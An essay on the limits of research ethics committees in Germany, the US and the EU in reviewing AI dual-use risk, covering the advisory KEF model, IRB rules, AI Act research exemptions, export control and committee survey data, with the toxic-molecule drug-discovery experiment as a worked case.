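# Why research ethics committees cannot compel AI researchers to take part in dual-use risk assessments, and what could change that

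## What a dual-use review is and where a committee's power ends

Dual-use research is research done for a good purpose whose results other people could use to do harm. Nuclear fission is the textbook case, since one discovery led to power stations, medical imaging and the bomb. A dual-use review takes a single project and asks how likely misuse is, how bad it would be, and whether the team can lower the risk by changing the work or holding back some of the results. At universities the reviewer is often a research ethics committee, a body that examines research projects on ethical grounds. (In the United States such a committee is an institutional review board, or IRB.)

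For most AI research, nobody has to request a dual-use review or follow the resulting advice. Germany is a good example because its universities and research institutes have set up more than a hundred committees to give such advice.

The term "dual use" comes from export control, where it marks goods with both civilian and military uses, and European Union export law still defines it that way. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) separates four current definitions: a loose newspaper one about research in the wrong hands, a civilian-or-military one, the legal one, and one based on whether something is used for a good or a bad purpose. Ethics committees mostly use the last. The choice matters because an army that uses a research result to defend its own country is not obviously misusing it, and much misuse is criminal or political and involves no army. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of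 dual use in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language), narrows the term further to deliberate, malicious reuse. Under this definition, a translation program that handles men and women differently may do harm, but that harm is a side effect and belongs to a different kind of review.

Almost any research could be misused, so reviewers worry chiefly about a narrower class, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The German definition comes from the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds academic research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences. Their *Scientific Freedom and Scientific Responsibility* (2022) defines research as being of concern if third parties could directly misuse its products to do significant harm to life, health, freedom, the environment or a few other protected goods. The main test is whether misuse would be direct,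 which a committee judges by considering what skills, specialist knowledge and equipment a misuser would still need. The clear case is a result that is dangerous on its own, without much further knowledge or effort.

### Why AI research is hard to sort

AI methods are general. Hähnel points out that a pattern-recognition algorithm that finds cancer cells could also help a weapon select its targets, and that the two versions would have much in common. The broad definition therefore makes nearly all of machine learning dual-use, so the label does not help distinguish between projects. The narrow definition covers too little, because a general method is usually several steps away from any particular harm and so fails the test of directness. A committee that applied the DURC definition strictly to research proposals would probably pass most AI projects and later regret passing a few of them.

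The uses are also unknown when the work begins. Hähnel places technologies in a grid of knowns and unknowns. Experiments that make pathogens more transmissible fall in the half where control and prevention remain possible, while disruptive AI systems fall among the "known unknowns", where people are aware of their own ignorance and prevention is hard. Reviewing the work later would help somewhat, because the harms often become clearer only once the code, the data or the model exists. However, the language researchers surveyed in *Thorny Roses* mostly thought about misuse while choosing an idea and while writing up.

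By then it may be too late, because AI results spread as code. Once a team has released a trained model, strangers can copy and alter the file, and nobody can recall it. A dangerous virus, by contrast, stays in a locked laboratory and takes trained people to handle. In chemistry, according to *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, machine-learning tools are now open to anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge. This is roughly why Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, wants the checks to come early in the research process. But reviewers can learn little at that stage, and a later review may come after release, so reviewing the proposal once is unlikely to be enough.

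### Committees that approve and committees that advise

Some ethics committees can stop a project. In the United States and a number of other countries, the law requires an institutional review board (IRB) to decide on research with human subjects. A team that wants to test a drug on patients, for example, must submit its plan and cannot start until the committee approves it. This arrangement combines a duty to submit projects for review with a binding decision, which can halt or alter a project and carries a penalty if the researcher ignores it.

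Committees that look at dual-use risk usually have neither, which is easy to miss because the same people may sit on both kinds of committee. Just over a third of the German institutions that have a point of contact for dual-use questions rely on an existing ethics committee whose remit they have widened. The University of Mannheim did this, and its committee calls in two extra members with relevant expertise for security-relevant cases. Widening the remit does not extend the committee's existing powers to these cases. Its authority over a drug trial comes from the rules for research on people, which don't cover a software project with no human participants. The application forms of these older committees also still deal mainly with the welfare of test subjects, as Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024) found in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*.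 An AI group could fill in such a form truthfully without mentioning misuse by a third party.

### How Germany came to have advisory committees

The German system grew out of an international dispute over bird flu research that began in 2011. Two groups, one at the University of Wisconsin and the other at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, had identified genetic changes that let the H5N1 avian influenza virus pass through the air between mammals. They hoped this would help health authorities to recognise dangerous strains early. Critics feared an accidental release, or that the findings would help somebody build a weapon. *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research* recounts that the virus killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, and that the question of what the groups should publish went to the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

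Two proposals for overseeing dual-use research were published in Germany in May 2014. On 7 May the German Ethics Council, an independent policy advisory body, called for legally binding rules. Its opinion, *Biosecurity* (2014), proposed a national DURC commission whose approval would be a condition of funding for such research. On 28 May the DFG and the Leopoldina issued their *Recommendations for Handling Security-Relevant Research* (2014), which built on rules the Max Planck Society had adopted in 2010 and left oversight largely to scientists. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, describes the two proposals as partly competing and argues that professional self-governance falls short where biosecurity is at stake. The universities and research institutes nevertheless built their committees on the DFG and Leopoldina model.

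That model has a legal and a practical justification. Article 5 of the German constitution protects the freedom of research, and legislators may restrict it only to protect other goods of constitutional rank. The practical justification is that research changes faster than statutes do, while scientists who know a field can spot a new problem early and respond flexibly. This is a decent argument for leaving the judgement to experts, but it does not settle whether researchers should be required to consult them.

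The 2014 recommendations called for each research institution to set up a committee for ethics in security-relevant research, or KEF, from the German *Kommission für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*. "Security-relevant research" is the usual German name for dual-use research. By September 2024, at least 122 KEFs or comparable bodies were advising more than 300 institutions. They are organised in different ways. The University of Greifswald has a specialised committee, TU Dresden convenes one when a case comes up, and 15 Bavarian universities of applied sciences share a single committee. Elsewhere, a single commissioner fills the role and brings in expertise as needed.

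The Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research works with the KEFs but has no authority over them. The DFG and the Leopoldina decided to create it in 2014, and it first met in February 2015. It normally has 12 members, all researchers, from different disciplines. They promote the recommendations, survey the KEFs, run meetings where KEF members share their experience, and supply model statutes, whose wording on when a researcher "should" seek advice matters. They do not rule on projects, because the Joint Committee's mandate leaves individual cases to the institution where the work takes place. If a KEF cannot handle a case, the Leopoldina may appoint a working group of specialists to weigh the risks and benefits, but this group also issues only a recommendation.

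DFG and Leopoldina updated their text in 2022, partly because so many committees now existed. They still write that in critical cases researchers must "make a personal decision about what is responsible in their research", and that the KEFs are there to advise them. The presidents of both bodies repeated this in their preface to the Joint Committee's 2024 report, but added that KEFs should become a more routine part of handling research of concern.

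### The toxic-molecule case

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) reported an experiment with software for designing medicines. Two of the team worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company. Such software normally predicts whether a candidate drug would be toxic, so that chemists can discard it. The team reversed the goal and had the software look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the model rated as even more toxic, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction, but the experiment did show that the software was easy to redirect.

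Members of the Joint Committee picked this study as a test case. *Applying Ethics in the Handling of Dual Use Research* (2024), by Jakob, Kraemer, Kraus and Lengauer, uses it in a simulated KEF consultation to try out the key questions that the Joint Committee recommends to KEFs. The DFG and the Leopoldina also print those questions in a brochure for researchers, *The Handling of Security-Relevant Research in Germany*, so anyone can follow how such a proposal would be handled. Suppose a group at a German university with a KEF had planned the same experiment.

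#### Noticing the risk

The researchers themselves decide whether their project raises a concern. The brochure gives them three things to check: whether the project is likely to be security-relevant, whether a cooperation partner might bring in a risk, and whether the work conflicts with the law, in which case they should also inform the institution's compliance office. These checks depend on a researcher already suspecting that there could be a problem. The real team specialised in predicting toxicity and, by its own account, "had not considered" that the same work could help to design toxic molecules until a Swiss government laboratory invited it to a conference on security, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*.

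They were probably not unusual. In the 2022 survey behind *Thorny Roses*, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and the largest group (31.8%) took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. The true level of attention may well be lower, because the survey recruited volunteers through Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit, and people who answer a questionnaire about misuse are presumably more interested in it than their colleagues.

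If the researcher does nothing at this point, the project goes ahead and the KEF never learns about it. The DFG does ask funding applicants to check their projects for such risks, which prompts more researchers to consider them, but applicants are still assessing their own work.

#### Asking for advice

If the group does notice, it then decides whether to approach the KEF. It has good reasons to do so, since the committee can bring in lawyers and ethicists, its approval offers some protection against later criticism, and a funder may want to see its opinion. But the review takes time, in a field where rivals are working on the same thing, and the answer may be unwelcome.

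At most institutions, a research group that skips a dual-use review will face no consequence, but there are exceptions. Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large publicly funded research centre, requires consultation for security-relevant projects, and its external funding department is among the bodies that check compliance. The Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology, a military research institute, reviews every project for dual-use research of concern (DURC). The institute's rule is stronger because it applies even when nobody has recognised a project as risky.

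#### Deliberation

Once a request arrives, the KEF decides how to examine it. The key questions cover the aims of the researchers and their sponsors, and whether the committee has the expertise to judge the project or needs outside experts. Reviewing the toxic-molecule project would require at least a chemist and someone who understands the software. The committee then asks whether the risk is new or already follows from published work, how likely direct misuse is, how much damage it could do, and what countermeasures exist. It also has to consider the harm of not doing the research.

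Reasonable members could disagree about directness. A list of molecules is not itself a weapon, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert note that somebody would still have to make most of the substances, test their stability and show what they do in the body. But the computation took only hours, and nobody is equipped to detect or treat a substance that nobody has described before. Publication is just as hard to judge. The team wanted to warn its own field, and researchers cannot guard against a misuse they have never heard of, but the same warning might give the idea to somebody who lacked it. To answer the key questions, members have to consider these points, but they decide for themselves how to weigh them.

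The researcher's role at this stage is to supply the facts. A purely advisory committee can do little if the research group stops answering or withdraws its request.

#### The vote

The committee is free to raise no objection, attach conditions, or advise against the project in its opinion. According to DFG and Leopoldina, the advice may lead to a less risky research strategy or an altered publication or, as a last resort, to halting the project or not publishing the results. For the toxic-molecule project, the obvious conditions would be to keep the generated list and the altered software confidential and to return to the committee before publishing. A KEF may also propose to review the project again later, when the risks are easier to judge, which suits AI work better than a single early verdict.

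All of these are advisory votes, which the researcher or the institution is free to disregard. A researcher who does nothing in response has still met all the consultation's requirements.

#### Aftermath

The decision now returns to the researcher, who under the 2022 recommendations weighs the KEF's opinion and decides personally what is responsible. If the group ignores the conditions and publishes everything, the KEF cannot penalize it. Criminal law, export controls and the Chemical Weapons Convention still apply, as they would without a KEF.

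Some reviews have one more stage. At Jülich, the committee sends its vote to the centre's executive board, which makes the final decision on the project. An advisory vote can therefore lead to a prohibition, but only if the board, acting for the employer, chooses to impose one.

Urbina and colleagues published their result as a warning and withheld the operational detail. That looks like a sensible compromise, and quite possibly the one a KEF would have suggested. If they had been at a German university and wanted to publish everything, a KEF could only have advised them not to.

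### Two separate gaps

Under this route, researchers have no duty to submit their projects, so a committee sees a project only if the people running it notice a risk and choose to mention it. The committee also has no means of enforcement, so if it objects to a project, it cannot make the researchers act on the objection.

Voluntary consultation and non-binding votes need different remedies. If a university required every AI group to consult its KEF, a group could still ignore the answer. Making the KEF's votes binding while leaving consultation voluntary might be worse than the present arrangement, because a group with a doubtful project would have a strong reason to stay away. The rules for clinical trials close both gaps. The German Ethics Council's 2014 plan would have come close to doing the same for DURC in the life sciences by tying funding to approval, but someone would still have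 had to recognise the project as DURC first.

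## What the rules require of AI researchers in Germany, the United States and the European Union

No general rule in Germany, the United States or the European Union requires AI researchers to submit a project for a misuse review. The binding rules they work under apply when a study involves people, a product reaches the market, or researchers share knowledge across borders. Texts that address misuse directly are mostly worded as recommendations. Some funders and American policy on dangerous biology set stricter conditions, but these do not create a general duty for AI research.

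### The German model statutes, old and new

Each German university or institute writes the statutes of its own KEF. The Joint Committee supplies a template in two versions. The 2016 version is DFG and Leopoldina's *Mustersatzung für Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung* (model statutes for committees for ethics in security-relevant research). The newer version, dated 5 December 2025, is an appendix to DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a guide to the committees' work. Neither version is binding until an institution adopts it, and institutions may adapt the wording to local conditions.

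Under Section 6(1) of the 2016 version, members of a university "should seek advice" from the KEF before starting a project that carries significant security-relevant risks. The German verb is *sollen*, which is stronger in legal drafting than the English "should". Lawyers normally read it as a duty that applies unless there is a good reason to depart from it. The same document uses *müssen* ("must") when it requires members to answer the KEF's questions truthfully and give it access to relevant documents, which suggests that the drafters deliberately did not make seeking advice a strict duty.

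The 2025 version keeps *sollen* but changes much of what surrounds it.

| | 2016 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | Those with significant risks, especially if third parties could misuse the results directly | Any potentially security-relevant project |
| What researchers should do | Seek advice | Apply for a review |
| Who can start a case | A member, by written request; the KEF may also take up tips | A member, by application; the KEF may also open a formal case itself |
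| Withdrawing a request | Allowed | Allowed only where appropriate in view of the security concerns |
| Answering the KEF's questions | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Force of the decision | An opinion, with no sentence on whether it binds | Expressly not binding |
| Who else receives the decision | The senate or a similar academic body | The institution's leadership |
| Serious or unexpected risks during the work | Researchers must report them | Researchers must report them |
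| Penalty for non-compliance | None | None |

The lower threshold matters a lot for AI. Under the 2016 wording, researchers had to consult the KEF only if they had already judged the risks significant, and the main example was work that could be directly misused. Somebody developing a general method could honestly conclude that the rule did not apply. The 2025 wording covers any project that might be security-relevant, and the guide's first key question is whether researchers can rule this out. Researchers who are unsure should therefore apply. Read literally, this wording covers much of machine learning, so the new version adds a filter. The chair makes a preliminary check, normally within two weeks, and the committee can clear harmless projects by a unanimous vote without a full review.

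The KEF's right to open a case on its own initiative is probably the most useful change. In 2016 a committee could already discuss a tip from a third party. It can now start a formal procedure based on one and ask the project's leaders to describe the work, normally within four weeks. If a colleague had told a KEF about the toxic-molecule experiment, the committee would not have had to wait for the team to come forward. A group that does not answer breaches its university's statutes, unless its members refuse on grounds that criminal procedure recognises, such as the risk of incriminating themselves.

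But somebody has to alert the committee first, and the committee may ignore anonymous tips. The template also sets no penalty for a researcher who neither applies nor answers. A university might treat a refusal as a breach of employment duties, but its power to do so would have to come from outside the template.

Section 11(5) of the revised version describes the decision as an aid to the researchers' own ethical judgement that does not bind them. The 2016 version had no such sentence, but it left responsibility with the researcher, so the practical position was much the same. A KEF may attach *Auflagen* to a favourable decision. German authorities use this word for enforceable conditions on a permit, but in a KEF decision such a condition affects only the committee's approval. A group that ignores it may continue the project but can no longer claim a favourable vote, which could be a problem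 if a journal or funder has asked for one.

Follow-up is still limited. If researchers report a serious new risk, the KEF may withdraw its approval or add conditions. It also sends its decision to the institution's leadership, so any objection reaches people who can act as employers, as the board at Jülich does. However, the leadership receives the decision only for information, and the template does not require it to respond. No one has to check later whether the group kept the conditions.

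Local rules vary a good deal. The University of Bonn's information sheet *Kommission zur Beratung sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung mit erheblichem Gefährdungspotential (FEG)* uses the 2016 formula, so researchers there should consult the committee only where the risks are significant. At Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, the committee advises both individual researchers and the rectorate, which runs the university (HHU, 2024). Its advice therefore reaches people who have some power to act on it, whatever the researcher decides.

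### Why German votes are advisory

Under Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, parliament may restrict research only to protect another constitutional good, such as life, health or human dignity. The restriction must also be proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would work as well and that the burden is reasonable. Courts expect parliament to set out serious restrictions of basic rights in a statute. Article 5(3) also binds public universities, so a university senate that gave its KEF a veto through its own bylaws alone would have a weak legal basis for doing so.

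Germany's protection of research freedom does not make compulsory review unconstitutional. German law already requires approval for drug trials and animal experiments. Löwer's constitutional law lecture *Wie frei ist die Forschung* lists ethics committees, alongside animal protection and genetic engineering, as a possible source of tension with research freedom.

Misuse is harder to regulate in this way. A drug trial itself endangers people whom the committee can identify, whereas dual-use research leads to misuse only if somebody else decides to do harm, perhaps years later and after a lot of further work. The DFG and Leopoldina's definition of research of concern fits the constitutional test fairly well, because it covers only research that could be directly misused to cause significant damage to goods that the constitution protects. A legislature could probably defend a veto over that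 narrow class, but it would have much more trouble defending one over general machine-learning methods, where the route from the research to any particular harm is long and uncertain.

A duty to submit a project for review interferes less with research than a veto does. The group loses time and some confidentiality, but the researcher still decides what happens to the project. The constitution therefore probably leaves more room for compulsory consultation than for binding committee votes. A 1978 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court offers some support for this view. The court upheld a Hessian provision that obliged academics to consider the social consequences of their findings, as long as the state read it narrowly, as a duty concerning grave consequences for constitutionally protected goods. But that provision required academics to consider consequences, not to submit files to a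 committee, so the ruling does not settle whether a compulsory dual-use review would be constitutional.

Some universities have adopted a broader measure, the civil clause, which is a voluntary commitment to do research only for civilian purposes. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert note that legal experts have repeatedly questioned whether such clauses are compatible with academic freedom. The clauses also generally don't cover misuse by criminals, terrorists or repressive governments. Several universities have turned to KEF advice to get out of this dispute. Case-by-case review, even if it were compulsory, is easier to defend as proportionate than a rule that excludes a whole class of purposes in advance.

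### The state higher education laws

Germany's 16 states are mainly responsible for higher education, so a state parliament could require researchers to submit projects to an ethics committee. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert list eight states whose laws call on universities to handle security-relevant research responsibly and to consider possible misuse: Bremen, Hesse, Lower Saxony, Brandenburg, Berlin, Saxony-Anhalt, Thuringia and Schleswig-Holstein. The act in Saxony-Anhalt requires universities to address the possible consequences of spreading and using their research results. These duties fall on the university as a whole, and it is hard to see how an individual researcher could break them.

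Brandenburg, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein go further, because their laws require the involvement of committees. This is the closest that German universities come to compulsory review under general law, but a law can require a university to set up a committee, or require the committee to deal with certain questions, without requiring researchers to submit their projects. Researchers have that duty only if the act or the university's own statutes impose it. Even then, the committee's opinion would be advisory unless the law gave the committee the power to stop work.

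The model statutes allow for a stricter law. Under Section 9(5) of the 2025 version, the KEF must open a case whenever the law requires a security assessment by an ethics committee and no other body is responsible for it. A state parliament that wanted compulsory review of AI models that design toxic molecules could use the existing procedure, which includes time limits, a right for researchers to comment and a duty to give reasons. It would still have to override the sentence that makes the decision non-binding and justify doing so under Article 5(3).

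### A reform debate about research security

Recent German reform proposals have focused on a related problem, research security. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe this as protecting research from interference by foreign states, including espionage and covert military use. In early 2024, the federal research ministry and the parliamentary group of the liberal FDP each published a position paper on it. Their proposals included a review of the KEFs and the Joint Committee, nationwide guidelines, a clearing centre involving ministries and security authorities, and official lists of critical foreign institutions and sensitive technologies.

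The German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments, has since proposed a National Platform for Knowledge Security. According to the DFG and the Leopoldina, scientists and political decision-makers would use it to weigh risks together and advise research institutions. The Council also wants a strategic dialogue forum attached to Germany's National Security Council.

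These plans could help KEFs with cases that require knowledge of a particular country or its armed forces, which many committees lack. They would do less about voluntary consultation and non-binding votes, since a platform's advice only helps if somebody asks for it and acts on it. Research security also focuses largely on partners. An AI group with no foreign members or sponsors would raise few such concerns, but if it posted its model online, a foreign intelligence service or a criminal could download it the same day.

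Screening for research security could crowd out the KEFs' existing work. In 2024, the presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina warned against overburdening the KEFs, whose core competence they saw as judging the potential for misuse of specific results and methods. In its new guide, the Joint Committee is cautious about whether security screening should become a core task at all and wants to see first what support structure emerges.

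Politicians are asking for more research with military uses. A draft law that the Bavarian government presented in early 2024 would ban civil clauses and oblige universities to cooperate with the German armed forces on request, in the interests of national security. The DFG and the Leopoldina point out that people can often misuse defensive measures for attack, so more research of this kind would presumably bring the KEFs more difficult cases. The Bavarian draft also suggests that governments will impose duties on universities when they consider the security interest strong enough, although so far they have been readier to require military cooperation than ethics review.

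### American review boards and the harms they may not weigh

The American system is stricter but applies to less research. IRBs get their binding power from the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, known as the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies fund or carry out and exempts some kinds of study. An IRB can demand changes to a study, reject it, or suspend it later if the researchers break the conditions of approval.

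Many AI projects fall outside the Common Rule because they don't involve human subjects. A human subject is, roughly, a living person with whom the researcher interacts to obtain data, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. The World Health Organization's report on ethics review, *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), notes that the American rules exclude studies of de-identified health records because of this definition. A group that trains a model on a public chemistry database also has no human subjects, so it has nothing to submit to an ethics committee.

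Even an experiment on people can go ahead without review by a research ethics committee. WHO describes a study in which Facebook altered users' news feeds to find out whether this changed the emotional tone of their posts. Facebook said that it had conducted an internal review. Cornell University, which co-sponsored the research, decided that its board did not need to review the study because the experiment was already over and the Cornell researcher had only analysed existing data. The study did not use AI, but AI researchers could divide work between a company and a university in the same way.

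Where an IRB does have jurisdiction, the regulation restricts what it may weigh. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. Under the same paragraph, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within its responsibility. A board may therefore count the value of new knowledge in a study's favour, but not the harm that others could later do with it.

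For example, if volunteers in an experiment talk to a chatbot designed to change their political opinions, the IRB must examine whether they understand what they are agreeing to and whether the conversations could distress them. It is not supposed to reject the study because a propagandist might copy the chatbot. This applies even if the misuse could happen next month and so is hardly a "long-range" effect, because the test concerns risks to subjects, and the propagandist's targets are not subjects.

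The restriction has a sensible purpose. Without it, a board could block a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked the policies that the findings might support. Universities also don't generally choose IRB members for their ability to forecast misuse. A board that had to consider every later application of a language model would probably guess or approve everything.

The Common Rule does not prevent a university from setting up a separate dual-use committee, and Section 46.112 allows university officials to reject a study that an IRB has approved. An American university could therefore make misuse review compulsory for its own staff, much as Jülich did in Germany.

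### The research exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law that sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of behavioural manipulation, and sets requirements for others. It also contains broad exemptions for science. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert quote the accompanying recital, in which the lawmakers explain that the Act should not otherwise affect research before that point. The Act also excludes military applications.

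The toxic-molecule experiment would very likely have qualified for both research exemptions. The team altered its software for a scientific study, and nobody placed the altered version on the market. The exemptions depend on the purpose and stage of the work and contain no exception for dangerous results, so the experiment would not have been disqualified because its output could help a poisoner.

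The exemptions have limits, but none of these limits leads to a misuse review of a research plan. A system that also serves a commercial purpose does not meet the "sole purpose" condition in Article 2(6). Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a team that tries out an unfinished system on the public cannot rely on it. Other EU law, including data protection law, continues to apply. Once a company places a model on the market, it takes on the duties of a model provider.

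Under the Act, making a model available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing. A university group that posts its model as part of a scientific paper may not be doing that, in which case the model can spread around the world without the Act applying to the people who made it. A company that later builds a product on the model may have duties under the Act, but the model is already public by then.

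WHO suggests that ethics committees might adopt the Act's approach and concentrate on research in the higher risk classes, with a faster procedure for the rest. This would save committees a lot of work, but it would be a poor guide to dual-use risk because the Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose. The software in the toxic-molecule case had a benign purpose until the team reversed it. Committees would also need to ask what could happen if someone changed a system's goal.

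### Export control

Export controls bind universities, and breaching them can be a crime. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation requires a licence to export certain goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. In Germany, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) issues these licences. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert explain that the rules cover technology in emails, on data carriers and in cloud storage, as well as "technical assistance" (passing on knowledge in intangible form). The rules also apply to visiting academics. A German AI group might therefore need a licence to send controlled software to a colleague outside the EU, or to teach a guest researcher how to use it.

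Export rules apply only to transfers, so if a group in Dresden developed dangerous software without foreign partners, they would not require anyone to examine the idea first. When a group plans a transfer, the authority considers what the item is, where it is going and how the recipient will use it. An ethics committee might ask whether the group should do the work at all, or whether a safer method would answer the same scientific question. An export licence settles neither question, and a group with a favourable KEF vote still needs any licence the law requires. Under the rules at HHU in Düsseldorf, the committee's ethical weighing does not affect projects and transfers governed by statute, such as the Foreign Trade and Payments Act.

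Export controls are also poorly suited to AI research. Export lists name particular items, and a general machine-learning model is usually not among them, although authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item if, for example, it may be intended for a chemical weapon. The controls on technology do not cover basic scientific research or information already in the public domain, so little remains to control once a group has lawfully published its code and data.

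It is less clear whether first publication needs a licence. In a rare test of the question, the Dutch government required the Erasmus group to obtain an export licence before sending its H5N1 bird flu paper to an American journal. A district court upheld this requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside two years later on procedural grounds, leaving the question open. If other governments took the Dutch government's view, export control could delay the publication of some dangerous results, but it would still apply only after researchers had produced them.

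But export law has led institutions to build internal checks that dual-use ethics mostly lacks. BAFA publishes a handbook for academia, aimed mainly at export control officers at research institutions, and the European Commission issued a non-binding compliance guide for research organisations in 2021. Export control officers see foreign shipments, guests and partners that a KEF may never hear about. Under the key questions in the Joint Committee's new guide, researchers should involve the compliance office when a legal rule might obstruct a project. A university could also have its export control officer alert the KEF to doubtful projects, since the new model statutes allow the committee to open a case on such information.

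### Where committee approval binds, and whether it reaches misuse

AI projects already face compulsory ethics review mainly in health research. According to WHO, most countries have put international standards for research on people into law or regulation, and those standards require review by an independent committee. Tests of AI tools meant for direct use on people, or meant to influence their behaviour, should go through this review first. One example is a hospital's trial of a diagnostic program on patients.

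The rules vary more for research that uses only data. India's medical research council requires ethics review for the use of health data sets, including the secondary use of medical records. Switzerland does not require review for anonymised data, and in the United Kingdom projects that use social media or location data need no ethics approval. The same AI study can therefore require review in one country and be exempt in another, although its results would be equally easy to misuse in both cases.

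Some of WHO's case studies show what committees ask when they do have authority. One project aimed to reconstruct faces from DNA for forensic and anthropological work, using data from 400 deceased people. A repressive government could use such a tool to identify protesters or single out an ethnic group. The committee asked about legal barriers to using the biological material, plans to commercialise the technology, and the algorithm's potential future uses. The last question could have opened a discussion of misuse, but nothing like the KEFs' key questions on misuse accompanied it.

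Another project looked for signs of depression in the voices of 25 adolescents, and a company carried out the analysis. The committee asked who would have access to the recordings and whether the company faced any restrictions on using the results. These are good questions about a known partner, but they do not cover the risk that a stranger could read the published paper and build a tool to pick out vulnerable teenagers.

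The new risks that WHO lists for research on AI tools mostly affect patients and participants: bias, loss of privacy, safety and cybersecurity failures, false output, and doctors trusting the tools too much. The cybersecurity risks include deliberate attackers, who might tamper with training data or steal patients' records. Those are attacks on the tool, whereas dual-use review is about people using the tool, or the knowledge behind it, to attack others. WHO leaves drug discovery to a separate report, so this one does not cover the toxic-molecule case.

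Companies can often avoid even this limited review. They may regard a study as product improvement, worry about disclosing intellectual property, or conclude that it does not count as research on people. Some use an internal ethics committee or pay an outside one. WHO wants governments to check that such committees judge independently. It also notes that a partnership between a university and a company might escape review if the company does the research alone and chooses not to submit it.

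WHO is wary of extending the mandate of existing ethics committees to cover misuse, though this would be the obvious remedy. Many committee members are volunteers, AI expertise is scarce, and the number of studies could overwhelm them. Committees also review plans before work starts, and some AI risks appear only late in a project or after it ends. International guidelines call for continuing review during a study, but committees often neglect it for lack of resources. Without more staff, a committee that also had to consider misuse might treat it as a formality.

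WHO offers several alternatives as considerations for others to develop, not as binding rules. Committees could require researchers to submit a risk assessment and an assessment of the project's wider social impact. Countries with little AI health research could set up one specialised national committee. New review bodies might take on work outside the existing committees' remit. The risk assessment requirement would be the easiest to extend to misuse, because a committee could refuse to process an incomplete application, but it would cover only projects that already have to go before a committee.

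WHO also sees a larger role for data access committees, which decide whether researchers may use a particular dataset. New Zealand's public health service has a similar body, a national AI governance group that reviews proposals to develop AI tools with the service's data or to introduce them into care. The group examined an algorithm to predict whether a patient was likely to die within six months, which is one of the country's conditions for assisted dying. The algorithm seemed feasible and potentially accurate, but the group raised concerns about who would see the prediction, how its visibility might affect the people involved, and whether doctors would come to rely on it.

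Those questions concern how people would use a result, which IRBs are not supposed to consider under the American regulation. The New Zealand group can ask them with some authority because developers need the health service's data or hospitals. It would have no comparable leverage over a team that trained a model on public data and published the code.

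## Surveys of committees: how many projects reach them and what follows

Voluntary consultation can work only if researchers bring their risky projects to a committee. The best figures on whether this happens come from Germany, where the Joint Committee has surveyed the KEFs four times. The KEFs discussed at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, and nine of these ended in a wholly negative vote. That is about one recorded case in eight years for each of the roughly 122 committees that existed by 2024. Some committees are only a few years old, and the true total is higher because many did not answer, but the number is still small for a research system of this size.

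These figures stop at 2023. The Joint Committee has since issued another report, covered in the DFG press release *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026), so the total has presumably grown.

### The 2022–23 survey

Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert give detailed results for the fourth survey, which covered 2022 and 2023. The Joint Committee surveyed the contacts that research institutions had named for security-relevant research. Answers were voluntary and confidential.

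| Fourth survey, 2022–23 | Number |
|---|---|
| Contact persons | 142 |
| Contact persons who replied | 72 |
| Committees at their institutions | 59 |
| Committees that advised on at least one project | 11 |
| Projects they advised on | at least 30 |
| Projects assigned to computer science | 2 |

Thirty cases across 59 committees in two years is about one case per committee every four years, so a member who served for three years could easily never see one.

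The cases were unevenly spread. Of the 59 committees, 48 reported none, and the other 11 averaged nearly three each. If the 30 cases had been distributed at random, about 24 committees would have had at least one. Some of this clustering must reflect what the institutions do, since a university with a high-security virus laboratory will have more to discuss than a music college. But it could also mean that only a few committees are well known on their campuses.

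Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert think that the actual number of cases is "significantly higher", because only about half of the contact persons replied. They are surely right about the total, but the rate per committee would rise only if the committees that did not reply handled more cases on average than those that did. For the average to reach even one case per committee per year, the 63 committees that did not reply would have had to handle cases at nearly seven times the rate of the others. It seems more likely that contact persons with nothing to report were less inclined to fill in a long questionnaire, in which case the true rate is lower than the survey suggests.

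The number of cases per year also does not seem to have grown. The first three surveys recorded 94 cases (the total minus those in the fourth), or roughly 16 a year, compared with 15 a year in 2022–23. The number of committees rose for most of the period and levelled off only in the last two years or so. This comparison is rough because different institutions may have answered each survey, but it gives no sign that setting up more committees brought in more projects.

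### What the committees decided

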